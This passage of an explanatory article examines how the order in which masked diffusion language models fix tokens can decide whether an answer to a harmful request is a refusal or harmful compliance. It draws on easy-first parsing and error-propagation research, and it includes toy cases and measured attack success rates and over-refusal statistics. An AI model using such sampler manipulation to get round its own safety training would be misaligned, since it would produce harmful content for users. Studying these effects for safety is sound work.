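# How the order of a model's decisions affects whether its output is harmful

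## What it means for a model to commit, and in what order

A language model produces text through a series of choices, each of which settles one token (a word or a piece of a word) and constrains the choices that follow. Most models work from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer family, can fill in an answer in almost any order, and an engineer can change that order without retraining the model. This raises the question of whether the order alone can determine if the finished answer is harmful.

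Before large language models existed, computational linguists studied the general problem under the name structured prediction, which means predicting an output whose parts depend on one another, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, treat such an output as a list of components and predict them in turn, using the input and all earlier predictions each time. For example, when a program labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or a determiner, the label it gave to the last word is good evidence about the next, because nouns often follow determiners. An early mistake can therefore cause later ones, which is one reason why some parsers settle the easiest attachments first.

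Daumé and colleagues also define how much a single choice adds to the expected loss of the finished output. The system makes the choice and completes the output in its usual way, and the resulting expected loss is compared with the expected loss after the best available alternative. Harm in a generated answer also depends on what follows a choice. "Sure" and "Sorry" are equally harmless as words, and the danger lies in the text that each leads to.

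### Provisional predictions and commitments

A provisional prediction is the model's current best guess for a position in the text that it has not yet fixed. A commitment is the moment when the model fixes such a guess, and its later choices must condition on it.

In a left-to-right model, which the literature calls autoregressive, the two nearly coincide. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampler, the code that turns probabilities into text, picks one token, which stays in the text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

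A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks, or masks. In each round, or denoising step, the model predicts a token for every blank at once, and the sampler keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next round. The model can continue from any partly filled answer because it was trained on texts with blanks in all sorts of arrangements. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each training text, mask each token with that probability, and train the network to restore the missing tokens.

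*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety measurements on the distinction between a token's position, which is where it stands in the finished text, and its step, which is when the sampler fixed it. In an autoregressive model the third token is always the third decision, but in a masked diffusion model the last token of an answer can be among the first that the sampler fixes.

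Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with the six tokens "Sorry , I can't help ." Real tokenizers split text a little differently, and the probabilities below are invented. The diffusion model in the right-hand column fixes two tokens per step.

| Step | Left-to-right model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Sorry □ □ □ □ □ | □ , □ □ □ . |
| 2 | Sorry , □ □ □ □ | Sorry , I □ □ . |
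| 3 | Sorry , I □ □ □ | Sorry , I can't help . |
| 4 | Sorry , I can't □ □ | finished |
| 5 | Sorry , I can't help □ | |
| 6 | Sorry , I can't help . | |

The diffusion model predicts all six tokens in its first step. It is most confident about the full stop, at 0.93, and the comma, at 0.81, and the sampler keeps those two. The most likely token for position 4 is "can", at 0.46, and the sampler leaves that position blank. In the second step, the model is most confident about "Sorry" and "I". It then predicts position 4 again with "Sorry" in its context, and "can't" is now more likely than "can". The third step completes the refusal.

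If the sampler instead fixes position 4 in the first step, "can" becomes part of the context, position 1 has to fit it, and the answer may well be "Sure , I can help ." The network, the request and the first round of predictions are the same in both runs. This toy case shows only that the procedure allows such an outcome, and it proves nothing about real models.

### The commitment policy

*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the sampler's role. Let M be the set of positions still blank at a given step.

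- A scoring map *r* assigns a number to each position in M. Ranking the positions from the highest score to the lowest gives the commitment order, and a tie goes to the position further left.
- A budget map *u* gives a whole number between 1 and the size of M. The sampler fixes the predictions at the top *u* positions and removes those positions from M.

The pair (*r*, *u*) is the commitment policy. The map *r* ranks the positions and *u* sets how fast the sampler works down the ranking, so the two are independent of each other. Both may depend on the prompt and the current state of the text. M can only shrink under this definition, so a fixed token stays fixed. Aigueperse and colleagues use the definition to make the two maps depend on a goal, such as the sentiment of the text, but it covers ordinary samplers equally well.

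Left-to-right generation is the policy in which position *i* has the score −*i* and the budget is always 1. A masked diffusion model can also run under this policy. As Yao points out in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), this does not make it autoregressive, because the network still receives the blanks after the current token as input, at least within the block it is working on.

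Most samplers for diffusion models rank positions by some measure of the prediction's certainty. The confidence rule uses the probability of the top token at each position. *JustOPD* (2026) traces it to 2022 work by Chang and colleagues on the image generator MaskGIT. The margin rule uses the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, and *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) credits it to Kim and colleagues in 2025. The entropy rule ranks positions from lowest to highest entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability.

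The rules agree in easy cases and can part company in hard ones. Here are three blank positions with invented probabilities:

| Position | Probabilities of the candidate tokens | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.11 | **0.74** |
| B | 0.50, then five tokens at 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.40** | 1.50 |
| C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The confidence rule fixes C first. The margin rule fixes B, whose top token is much more likely than the next. The entropy rule fixes A, where two tokens share almost all the probability and are nearly tied. If those two tokens were "can" and "can't", the entropy rule would choose the most consequential word of the answer first and almost at random, while the margin rule would leave it until last.

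None of these rules follows from the theory of diffusion models. Nie and colleagues write that the sampler should in principle choose at random which predictions to keep, since that matches the masking process used in training. They adopted the confidence rule as a heuristic that works well. They call it "low-confidence remasking", which can be confusing because the tokens it turns back into blanks were only provisional. Remasking in the stricter sense reopens a token that the sampler had already fixed.

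*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes three ways to set the budget: a fixed number of tokens per step, a threshold that lets through every position whose top token is likely enough, and an entropy allowance that the sampler uses on the most certain positions first. The last two always fix at least one token per step so that generation ends. A large budget makes a model fast, but the model predicts all the tokens fixed in one step at the same time, so it can't base any of them on the others. In the six-token example, it predicted "can't" and "help" this way.

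*Cord* (2026) notes that the order would not matter for a perfectly fitted model. The policy has an effect because real models are imperfect. The choice of orders is also narrower in practice. Nie and colleagues offer the option of dividing an answer into blocks and completing them from left to right, with free choice only inside each block. Yao studied LLaDA-2.1-mini, a later member of the same model family, with blocks of 32 tokens and a budget of one. Under both the confidence rule and the margin rule, the model filled in its content tokens in nearly the same order as strict left-to-right generation. The exceptions were mostly end-of-text markers, which these rules tended to fix early when the answer was short. Swapping one of these rules for another in an experiment may therefore change the actual order less than their definitions suggest.

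### LLaDA, Dream and their successors

Most research on diffusion and safety uses two open models, LLaDA and Dream. Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, introduced LLaDA in February 2025. It has 8 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream has 7 billion parameters and comes from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and retrained it on 580 billion tokens to fill in blanks. Because the two models have different origins, a result that holds for both is less likely to be specific to one training method, though Dream may have kept some of Qwen2.5's tendency to work from left to right.

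Each model has a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The aligned versions of LLaDA and Dream are labelled "Instruct". Nie and colleagues made the LLaDA version by fine-tuning on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, without the reinforcement learning used for many commercial models.

Most language models are still autoregressive in late 2026, as Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, observes in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), but diffusion now extends well beyond LLaDA. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) reports open masked diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters. Google's open-weight DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, at about 1,500 tokens a second on a single chip (Thakoor, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*,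 2026). Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the company's commercial model Mercury 3, released in October 2026, outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Both of those rivals are built for speed, so diffusion models now compete with other fast models but not yet with the most capable ones.

*From Interface to Inference* notes that the makers of closed diffusion models have not fully disclosed how their systems work. It is therefore unclear whether findings about commitment in LLaDA and Dream apply to those models.

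### What counts as a harmful outcome

In experiments on this question, a harmful outcome is an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Researchers give the model a standard set of such requests, and a second language model, called the judge model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The name is a little misleading, because researchers report the rate even when nobody has disguised the request or tampered with the model.

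Wang and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B as their judge. On StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, they measured an attack success rate of 86.26% for the base version of LLaDA and 1.29% for the aligned version. For Dream, the rates were 66.45% and 1.92%. When a change in commitment policy moves the attack success rate, the size of that change can be compared with these gaps between base and aligned models.

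The judges are less reliable than their wide use suggests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of them, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and so included few plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The result therefore casts more doubt on studies of elaborate attacks, where garbled or half-compliant answers are common, than on a contrast as wide as 86% against 1%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds that judges agree only moderately on individual answers and warns against taking any single judge's rate as the truth, so a difference of a few points under one judge is weak evidence.

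A sampler that replied "Sorry, I can't help" to every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs its own measurement. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (*r* = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

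Over-refusal matters especially for methods that fix words of refusal early, because harmless questions can contain alarming words. Ordinary tests of usefulness tend to miss it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion models on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The undefended model refused 12.22% of them. A defence called RPO raised that figure by 16.11 percentage points, but caused refusals on fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and programming questions.

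## Easy-first parsing and how its errors spread

Dependency parsing works out which word in a sentence depends on which. In "a brown fox jumped with joy", the words "a" and "brown" depend on "fox", "fox" depends on "jumped", "joy" depends on "with", and "with" depends on "jumped". Linguists call each link an arc, which runs from a parent to the child that depends on it. Lucien Tesnière wrote in 1959 that such connections form the scaffolding of the sentence (quoted in Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Every word has exactly one parent, and the main word, here "jumped", has an artificial root as its parent, so the arcs form a tree. A parser learns to build such trees from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which people have already marked the correct arcs.

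Two kinds of parser dominated the field in the 2000s. *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models* (McDonald and Nivre, 2007) compared the leading example of each. MaltParser is greedy. It moves through the sentence from left to right, takes the highest-scoring action at each point, and never goes back. It can use all the structure it has built so far as evidence for the next action. MSTParser scores every possible arc and searches for the tree with the highest total. It makes no early commitments, but the search is feasible only if the parser scores arcs singly or in pairs, so it can't use larger pieces of structure as evidence.

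### The easy-first algorithm

Goldberg and Elhadad (2010), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Easy-First Non-Directional Dependency Parsing*, kept the greedy method but not the left-to-right order. They had noticed that human annotators rarely work in a fixed direction. Annotators first link the obvious neighbours, wherever they occur in the sentence, and leave the difficult attachments until most of the structure is in place.

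The parser works with a list called *pending*, which at the start holds the words of the sentence in order. For each pair of neighbours in the list, it considers two actions:

- *AttachLeft* makes the left-hand word the parent of the right-hand word.
- *AttachRight* makes the right-hand word the parent of the left-hand word.

A scoring function scores every action, and the parser takes the highest-scoring one anywhere in the sentence. The new child is removed from the list, with any children of its own still attached to it. The parser then updates the scores near the change and chooses again. A sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 actions, after which only the main word is left. This commitment policy has a budget of one, and a single score determines both which arc to build and where.

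Goldberg and Elhadad give the scores for their example sentence. The last column of the table shows the scores for one arc in the correct tree, the attachment of "with" to "jumped".

| Step | Pending list | Action taken | Score of that action | Score for attaching "with" to "jumped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, brown, fox, jumped, with, joy | "brown" goes under "fox" | 403 | −152 |
| 2 | a, fox, jumped, with, joy | "a" goes under "fox" | 314 | −176 |
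| 3 | fox, jumped, with, joy | "fox" goes under "jumped" | 270 | −149 |
| 4 | jumped, with, joy | "joy" goes under "with" | 186 | −161 |
| 5 | jumped, with | "with" goes under "jumped" | 430 | 430 |

The arc is correct from the start, yet its score stays well below zero for four steps and then rises sharply to 430. One reason is that building a correct arc too early can rule out another correct arc. The parser removes a word from the list once it has a parent, so if it attached "with" in step 1, "joy" could no longer become a child of "with" and would have to attach to the wrong word. The other reason is that "with" alone gives little indication of what it modifies, whereas "with joy" plainly describes how somebody jumped. The scoring function includes features to capture this evidence, which combine the possible parent, the preposition and the noun below the preposition.

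A treebank records which arcs are correct but not the order in which to build them, so the parser has to learn the order. All its weights start at zero, and it parses the training sentences one after another. An action is valid if the arc it adds is in the correct tree and the child already has all its own children. The parser carries out the top-scoring action only if it is valid. Otherwise, the training procedure lowers the weights of the features behind that action, raises those behind the highest-scoring valid action, and tries again until a valid action scores highest.

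This procedure does not specify which of several valid actions should come first. Features that reliably indicate a correct arc gain weight, so the parser takes the actions they support earlier. Goldberg and Elhadad also tried rewarding the leftmost valid action or a random one, and accuracy was nearly the same.

Because the parser never carries out an invalid action during training, it learns only from partial trees without mistakes. Its first mistake in use therefore leaves it with a kind of partial tree it was not trained on, which can lead to further mistakes. Later researchers tried to address this problem by training parsers on their own errors.

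### The same idea in tagging

Easy-first parsing grew out of work on part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. *Bidirectional Inference with the Easiest-First Strategy for Tagging Sequence Data* (Tsuruoka and Tsujii, 2005) proposed repeatedly tagging the easiest remaining word until every word was tagged. The easiest word was chosen by the same confidence rule that diffusion models use today, applied to tags instead of tokens.

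They print the order in which their tagger handled one 14-token sentence, "The company had sought increases totaling $ 80.3 million , or 22 % ." It tagged the comma first, then the dollar sign, the full stop and "The". It tagged "had", "totaling", "increases" and "sought" last. Punctuation and articles are nearly unambiguous, while a word such as "sought" can be a past tense or a participle, and its neighbours help to decide which.

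Tsuruoka and Tsujii compared several orders on the same development data from the Penn Treebank, a large annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* text:

| Order of tagging | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 97.13 | 2,461 |
| Search over all orders | 97.12 | 34 |
| Left to right | 96.92 | 844 |
| Right to left | 96.89 | 902 |
| Easiest last | 96.58 | 2,360 |

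The most telling comparison is between easiest first and easiest last, because both are greedy, neither has to work from left to right, and they differ only in ranking. Reversing the ranking lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, so easiest first made about one-sixth fewer errors than easiest last. It beat left-to-right tagging by only 0.21 points, but the left-to-right tagger used a search method that does not commit to each tag immediately. The differences are small partly because most words have an obvious tag whatever the order.

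Shen, Satta and Joshi (2007), in *Guided Learning for Bidirectional Sequence Classification*, objected that easiest-first was only a rule of thumb, because the classifier's training ignored the order. They trained the classifier and the order together. In their example, "Agatha found that book interesting", a left-to-right tagger has to decide whether "that" is a determiner, as in "that book", or a conjunction, as in "found that it rained", before it has tagged "book". Their tagger would first tag "book" as a noun, "interesting" as an adjective and "found" as a past-tense verb, which makes it easy to tag "that" as a determiner. Goldberg and Elhadad adapted this training method.

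With greedy tagging, the error rate on the development data was 2.84% with the free order and 2.94% with left-to-right order. Shen and colleagues say the gap is not large, and expect more benefit on tasks with more ambiguity. They also found that the free order was harder to learn. Under a gentler training scheme that worked for left-to-right tagging, the free-order tagger failed to converge because there were too many possible orders.

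This difference in training limits how far the parsing results apply to diffusion models. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) explicitly links the two fields by using the name "Easy-First" for fixing the least uncertain position first. But the usual diffusion samplers choose their order from the model's probabilities, as Tsuruoka and Tsujii did, whereas Goldberg and Elhadad's parser learned when an arc was ready to be built. Without that training, a sampler that ranks tokens by probability can fix a very probable token at the wrong time.

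### Accuracy and whole sentences

Goldberg and Elhadad trained all three parsers on the same part of the Penn Treebank and tested them on another. Accuracy is the share of tokens that received the correct parent, and the last column gives the share of sentences with no wrong arcs.

| Parser | Accuracy (%) | Main word correct (%) | Whole sentence correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaltParser (greedy, left to right) | 88.36 | 87.04 | 34.14 |
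| Easy-first | 89.70 | 91.50 | 37.50 |
| MSTParser (global search) | 90.05 | 93.95 | 34.64 |

Easy-first beat the left-to-right parser on every measure. Compared with global search, it got slightly fewer arcs right but nearly three percentage points more sentences entirely right. On a smaller English dataset with a different style of annotation, easy-first parsed 29.43% of sentences perfectly, compared with 24.76% for each of the other two parsers. *Easy First Dependency Parsing of Modern Hebrew* (Goldberg and Elhadad, 2010) reports a gain over left-to-right parsing in Hebrew as well. Its easy-first parser reached an accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 80.3% for the left-to-right MaltParser and 83.6% for the basic version of MSTParser.

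If a parser gets more arcs wrong than another but parses more sentences perfectly, its errors must be concentrated in fewer sentences. Goldberg and Elhadad attribute this to error propagation. Their parser is still greedy, and once it has made one mistake, it is likely to make another, but it often avoids the first mistake altogether. On average, it found the correct parents of over 60% of the tokens before its first error.

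The explanation fits the results, but the 60% figure is weaker support than it looks. Goldberg and Elhadad give no matching figure for MaltParser, so we can't tell how much of the delay is due to the order. If the average includes the 37.5% of sentences with no error, the first error in the remaining sentences probably came before the halfway point. A late first error is also partly built into the method, since a parser that saves its hardest decisions for last tends to make its mistakes late. The evidence in favour of the order is the higher number of perfect sentences.

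Changing the order also changed *which* sentences were parsed correctly. Goldberg and Elhadad calculated the results of always picking the best of several parsers' outputs for each sentence. Picking between MaltParser and MSTParser would give 44.03% perfect sentences, and adding the easy-first parser would raise this to 49.79%. The easy-first parser therefore perfectly parsed 5.76% of sentences on which both of the others made mistakes. Two orders with similar average scores may still succeed and fail on different inputs.

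An easy-first parser cannot always postpone hard decisions. Goldberg and Elhadad found that many of their parser's mistakes involved a prepositional phrase after a relative clause, as in "I saw the boy who ate the pizza with my eyes", where "with my eyes" belongs to "saw". The parser builds its trees from the bottom up, and a word must collect all its children before it can become a child itself. The parser therefore has to decide whether "with my eyes" belongs to "pizza" before it can attach "pizza" to "ate". At that point the scoring function covers only the two structures being joined and two more on each side, which include neither "saw" nor "boy", so the parser must decide without the evidence it needs. MSTParser, which compares whole trees, is less affected by such cases.

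Diffusion models that complete an answer block by block have a similar limit. The sampler can leave a block's hardest token until last, but it must still choose that token before generating any of the next block.

### How one error leads to another

Before anyone measured error propagation directly, the evidence for it came from patterns in parsers' mistakes. McDonald and Nivre compared MaltParser and MSTParser on 13 languages and found almost the same overall accuracy, 80.75% and 80.83%. But MaltParser did better on short sentences and on arcs between nearby words, and worse on long arcs and on those near the root of the tree. Error propagation would produce this pattern, because MaltParser usually builds long arcs and those near the root last, after it has had more chances to make mistakes. However, the two parsers also differ in their training and in the evidence they use, and long arcs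 are harder in any case, so the pattern alone can't show that early errors caused the later ones.

Errors also cluster in parsers that don't make decisions one at a time. In *Identifying Cascading Errors using Constraints in Dependency Parsing*, Ng and Curran (2015) forced parsers to get certain arcs right and measured the effect on the others. In one sentence of 17 arcs, MSTParser had chosen "expected" as the main word instead of "was", and nine arcs were wrong. When Ng and Curran forced the correct main word, only three arcs were wrong. One of those was an unrelated mistake, and the other two were new. MSTParser searches over whole trees, so an early decision could not have caused the original errors. The arcs of a tree constrain each other, so a parser that chooses the wrong main word will also choose other wrong arcs that fit with it. A cluster of errors therefore doesn't prove that an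 early decision caused them.

Their experiment also separates how common an error is from how much else depends on it. Correcting every wrongly attached prepositional phrase raised MSTParser's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points directly and by only 0.3 points through effects on other arcs. Correcting punctuation attachments indirectly raised it by 1.7 points, even though the scoring ignored the punctuation marks themselves. The wrong punctuation arcs often reached far across the sentence and blocked correct arcs along the way. Ranking decisions by difficulty doesn't reflect how widely even a seemingly trivial decision can affect others.

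Lê and Fokkens (2017), in *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to measure how errors propagate. They used Chen and Manning's 2014 neural network parser, which is greedy and works from left to right. The parser keeps the words it is working on in a stack. At each step, it either moves the next word of the sentence onto the stack or links the top two words as parent and child and removes the child from the stack.

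Lê and Fokkens distinguish a *decision error*, an action that lowers the quality of the best tree the parser can still reach, from an *arc error*, a wrong arc in the finished tree. They use the phrase "waves hit stocks themselves on the Big Board" to illustrate the two ways one decision error can lead to several arc errors.

One parsing error can mechanically force others. Suppose the parser makes "Board" a child of "Big", when it should be the other way round. "Board" leaves the stack and can take no more children, so "the" can't attach to it. Nor can "Board" attach to "on", because it already has a parent. Both "the" and "on" end up linked to "Big", so the tree has three wrong arcs, however good the parser's later choices are.

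In the induced route, the parser attaches "stocks" to "hit" before "stocks" has collected its child "themselves". The arc is correct but premature, like an early attachment of "with" in the fox example, because "themselves" can no longer attach to its proper parent. The parser then makes "themselves" the parent of "on", although it could still have attached "on" to "hit". The first error may have caused the second by changing the features the parser used to make its next choices, or the parser might have made the second error anyway.

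The sequence of actions cannot show which of these happened, so Lê and Fokkens parsed the sentences again. They corrected one decision error, let the parser continue, and added one more correction in each run until the tree was right. If a sentence had three decision errors and needed three corrections, they treated the errors as independent. If two corrections were enough, they counted the remaining error as propagated. This is a causal test because it changes one decision and checks whether a later one changes.

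On the Penn Treebank test set, the parser made 5,177 decision errors, which directly caused 7,069 wrong arcs, or about 1.4 per error. Of the decision errors, 1,399, or 27.0%, disappeared once earlier ones had been corrected. In some sentences, however, the parser made new mistakes after a correction. These added 411 errors, so the net reduction was 988 errors, or 19%. When Lê and Fokkens used reinforcement learning to train the parser on its own imperfect attempts, the share of errors that disappeared after earlier ones were corrected fell from 27% to about 23% in their better versions.

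The parser would have made roughly three quarters of its wrong decisions even if all its earlier decisions had been correct. This is evidence against the idea that most errors in a greedy system stem from a single early mistake. A better order could still prevent some of these independent errors by giving the parser more context for each decision, so its benefit isn't limited to the remaining quarter.

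The mechanical route depends on the rules of tree-building, under which one arc makes others illegal, and text has few such rules. A model that has fixed "Sure" as its first word can still refuse in the next sentence, and if it does not, that is because "Sure" has made a refusal improbable. Errors in a language model should therefore spread mainly by the induced route, which makes the 27% figure the closer parallel. However, that figure is an average over errors at every point in a sentence, with no separate estimate for the first few decisions, which matter most in work on refusals.

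### Beam search

The classic remedy for early mistakes in parsing is beam search. The parser keeps a fixed number of partial parses, called the beam, instead of just one. At each step it extends every parse in the beam in all possible ways and keeps the extensions with the highest total scores. The parser can recover from a wrong action if a correct alternative stays in the beam until later evidence raises its score.

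Zhang and Nivre (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Global Learning and Beam-search on Transition-based Dependency Parsing*, tested how much this helps a left-to-right parser. They varied the size of the beam in training and in testing separately:

| Beam in training | Beam in testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 1 (greedy) | 89.04 |
| 1 (greedy) | 64 | 79.34 |
| 64 | 1 (greedy) | 87.07 |
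| 64 | 64 | 92.27 |

With a beam of 64 in both training and testing, the parser made almost 30% fewer errors than the greedy version. When the beam was used only in testing, accuracy fell by nearly ten points. Zhang and Nivre explain that a beam introduces kinds of wrong parses that were absent from the greedy parser's training, so it has not learned to give them low scores. They found a smaller loss with parsers trained on single actions. These parsers learn to compare the actions available in one situation, so their scores for sequences that pass through different situations may not be comparable. More search can therefore make the output worse if the parser was not trained for it.

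Beam search also improved the parsing of long sentences, but as sentence length increased from 20 to 50 words, the beam-search parser's accuracy still fell as fast as MaltParser's. Zhang and Nivre suggest that a beam of fixed size does less to limit error propagation in longer sentences because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length.

Easy-first parsing can use a beam too. In *Easy-First POS Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Beam Search*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2013) observe that after one incorrect action, the greedy easy-first parser can no longer reach the correct tree. With a beam of eight, accuracy on the Penn Treebank rose from 91.72% to 92.47%, and the share of sentences parsed perfectly rose from 44.04% to 46.07%. These figures leave out punctuation, so they are not comparable with those from 2010. The beam also slowed the parser from 221 sentences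 per second to 39 on the development data.

The improvement is much smaller than the one in Zhang and Nivre's experiment. That may be because easy-first parsing leaves fewer early mistakes for a beam to repair, but Ma and colleagues also used a smaller beam and started from a stronger greedy parser, so the comparison is only suggestive. The beam still helped, which shows that the greedy parser lost some accuracy by committing too soon, even with a good order.

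Their work also showed that training is complicated by the fact that many different sequences of actions lead to the same tree. In "I am valid", for instance, the parser can attach "I" to "am" before or after it attaches "valid". The order matters only when one decision rules out another or changes its score. A training method for free-order parsers has to avoid penalising a sequence merely because it reaches the right tree in a different order.

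By the late 2010s, the gap between greedy and global parsers had almost closed. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) point out that most newer left-to-right parsers had gone back to greedy search, apparently without losing accuracy. These parsers used neural networks that process the whole sentence before the first action, so each word's representation already contains information about words far to its right. Kulmizev and colleagues also gave a greedy and a global parser word representations from the language models ELMo and BERT. In tests on 13 languages, the greedy parser benefited more, and the two became almost equal in accuracy and made very similar kinds of errors.

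Better representations thus removed much of the need for a better parsing order or a beam. But a parser receives the complete sentence as input and only has to predict the arcs. When a language model fixes its first token, it has the complete request, but the rest of the answer does not yet exist for it to encode. A stronger network can draw more from the request, but it can't use evidence from later words of the answer until those words exist.

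## When the order of decisions can change the result

The greedy parsers took the highest-scoring action at every step. A language model can instead draw its tokens at random, each with the probability that the model gives it, and then the order of the decisions may make no difference at all. This follows from the chain rule of probability. For two choices A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

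A model with exact probabilities therefore produces any given pair just as often whether it samples A or B first, and the same is true for any number of choices. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that a masked diffusion model with perfect predictions would generate the same distribution of texts in every order. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any sampler that fixes one token at a time. If every text keeps its probability, reordering cannot change the total probability of harmful texts.

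Order can therefore affect harm only if the model's probabilities are wrong, if the sampler doesn't draw tokens according to those probabilities, or if it fixes several tokens at once. All three are common.

### An answer in two parts

Suppose that an answer to a dangerous request has just two parts. The opening either refuses or complies, and the body is either safe or harmful. The model gives the combinations these invented probabilities, which we can take to be exact:

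| | Safe body | Harmful body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Comply | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

If the model samples the opening first, it complies 65% of the time, and a harmful body follows in 0.40/0.65 of those cases, which is 40% of all answers. If it samples the body first, the body is harmful 40% of the time, and the opening is then certain to be "comply". Other ways of choosing give different results:

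| Procedure | Possible answers | Harmful bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Sample one part at a time, in either order | All three, at their own probabilities | 40% |
| Take the likeliest option, opening first | Comply, harmful | 100% |
| Take the likeliest option, body first | Refuse, safe | 0% |
| Sample both parts at once | All three, plus "refuse" with a harmful body | 40% |
| Take the likeliest option for both parts at once | Comply, safe | 0% |
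| Sample both parts, keep the likelier one, then sample the other again | All three, at altered probabilities | 54% |

### Taking the likeliest option

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token. Under the confidence rule, it fixes "comply" first, because its probability of 0.65 is higher than the 0.60 for "safe". The margin and entropy rules would also start with the opening. Given "comply", a harmful body has a probability of 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the sampler starts with the body, it fixes "safe" at 0.60 and then "refuse" at 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. The probabilities are exact and the same in both cases, so the order alone determines whether the answer is harmful.

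The confidence rule worked as a greedy method should and found the most likely pair. The result was harmful because the model gives harmful compliance more probability than any other answer. The body-first order avoids that answer only by missing the most likely pair.

Yao attributes such differences to how each order spreads an answer's probability over the steps. The refusal has a probability of 0.35 in both orders. With the opening first, the two steps have probabilities of 0.35 and 1, and greedy decoding picks "comply" over "refuse" at the first step. With the body first, the steps have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58, and greedy decoding picks the refusal at both. A single improbable step can therefore make greedy decoding miss the whole answer. Under simplifying assumptions about the competing tokens, Yao proves that greedy decoding is most likely to recover an answer of a given total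 probability when every step has the same probability.

Deciding the body first is not always safer. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.30 to a refusal with one safe body, 0.25 to a refusal with a different safe body, and 0.45 to compliance with a harmful body. If the opening is decided first, greedy decoding picks "refuse", which has a total probability of 0.55, and the answer is safe. If the body is decided first, greedy decoding picks the harmful body because it is more probable than either safe one, and the only opening that fits it is "comply". This kind of split is plausible because real refusals come in many wordings.

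Order can change the result of greedy decoding in real models too. In *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) had versions of LLaDA and Dream greedily fill in four adjacent missing tokens in eight different orders. The eight orders typically produced two different results when all the text after those tokens was also missing, but order made no difference when only those four were missing. An answer the model has only just begun resembles the first case, since none of its later text exists yet.

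A sampler can also distort the probabilities while appearing to draw at random. LLaDA's low-confidence remasking draws a candidate token for every blank, then keeps the candidate with the highest probability. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* contrasts this with first choosing the position, by the probability of its top token, and then drawing a token for it. Researchers have called both methods "confidence-based decoding", and the two are identical when the sampler is greedy. With random draws, only the method that chooses the position first leaves the distribution unchanged.

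In the two-part example, drawing first raises the share of harmful answers from 40% to 54%. The sampler draws "comply" for the opening 65% of the time and always keeps it, which leads to a harmful body in 40% of all runs. In another 14% of runs, it draws "refuse" for the opening and "harmful" for the body. It keeps "harmful" because its probability is 0.40, compared with 0.35 for "refuse", and the opening then has to become "comply". Refusals fall from 35% to about 12%.

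The distortion grows with the number of blanks, because an unlikely candidate has to beat a candidate from every other position. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* gives an extreme example with ten possible answers of 128 tokens each, no two of which share a token at any position. The likeliest answer has a probability of 0.2, yet the sampler would produce any of the other nine less than once in a trillion runs. Real answers have much more in common than these, but in tests on LLaDA the sampler still mostly fixed the likeliest token, even at settings meant to make unlikely tokens more common. The sampler therefore makes the model's likeliest answer even more likely, whether that is a refusal or a harmful reply.

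### Fixing several tokens at once

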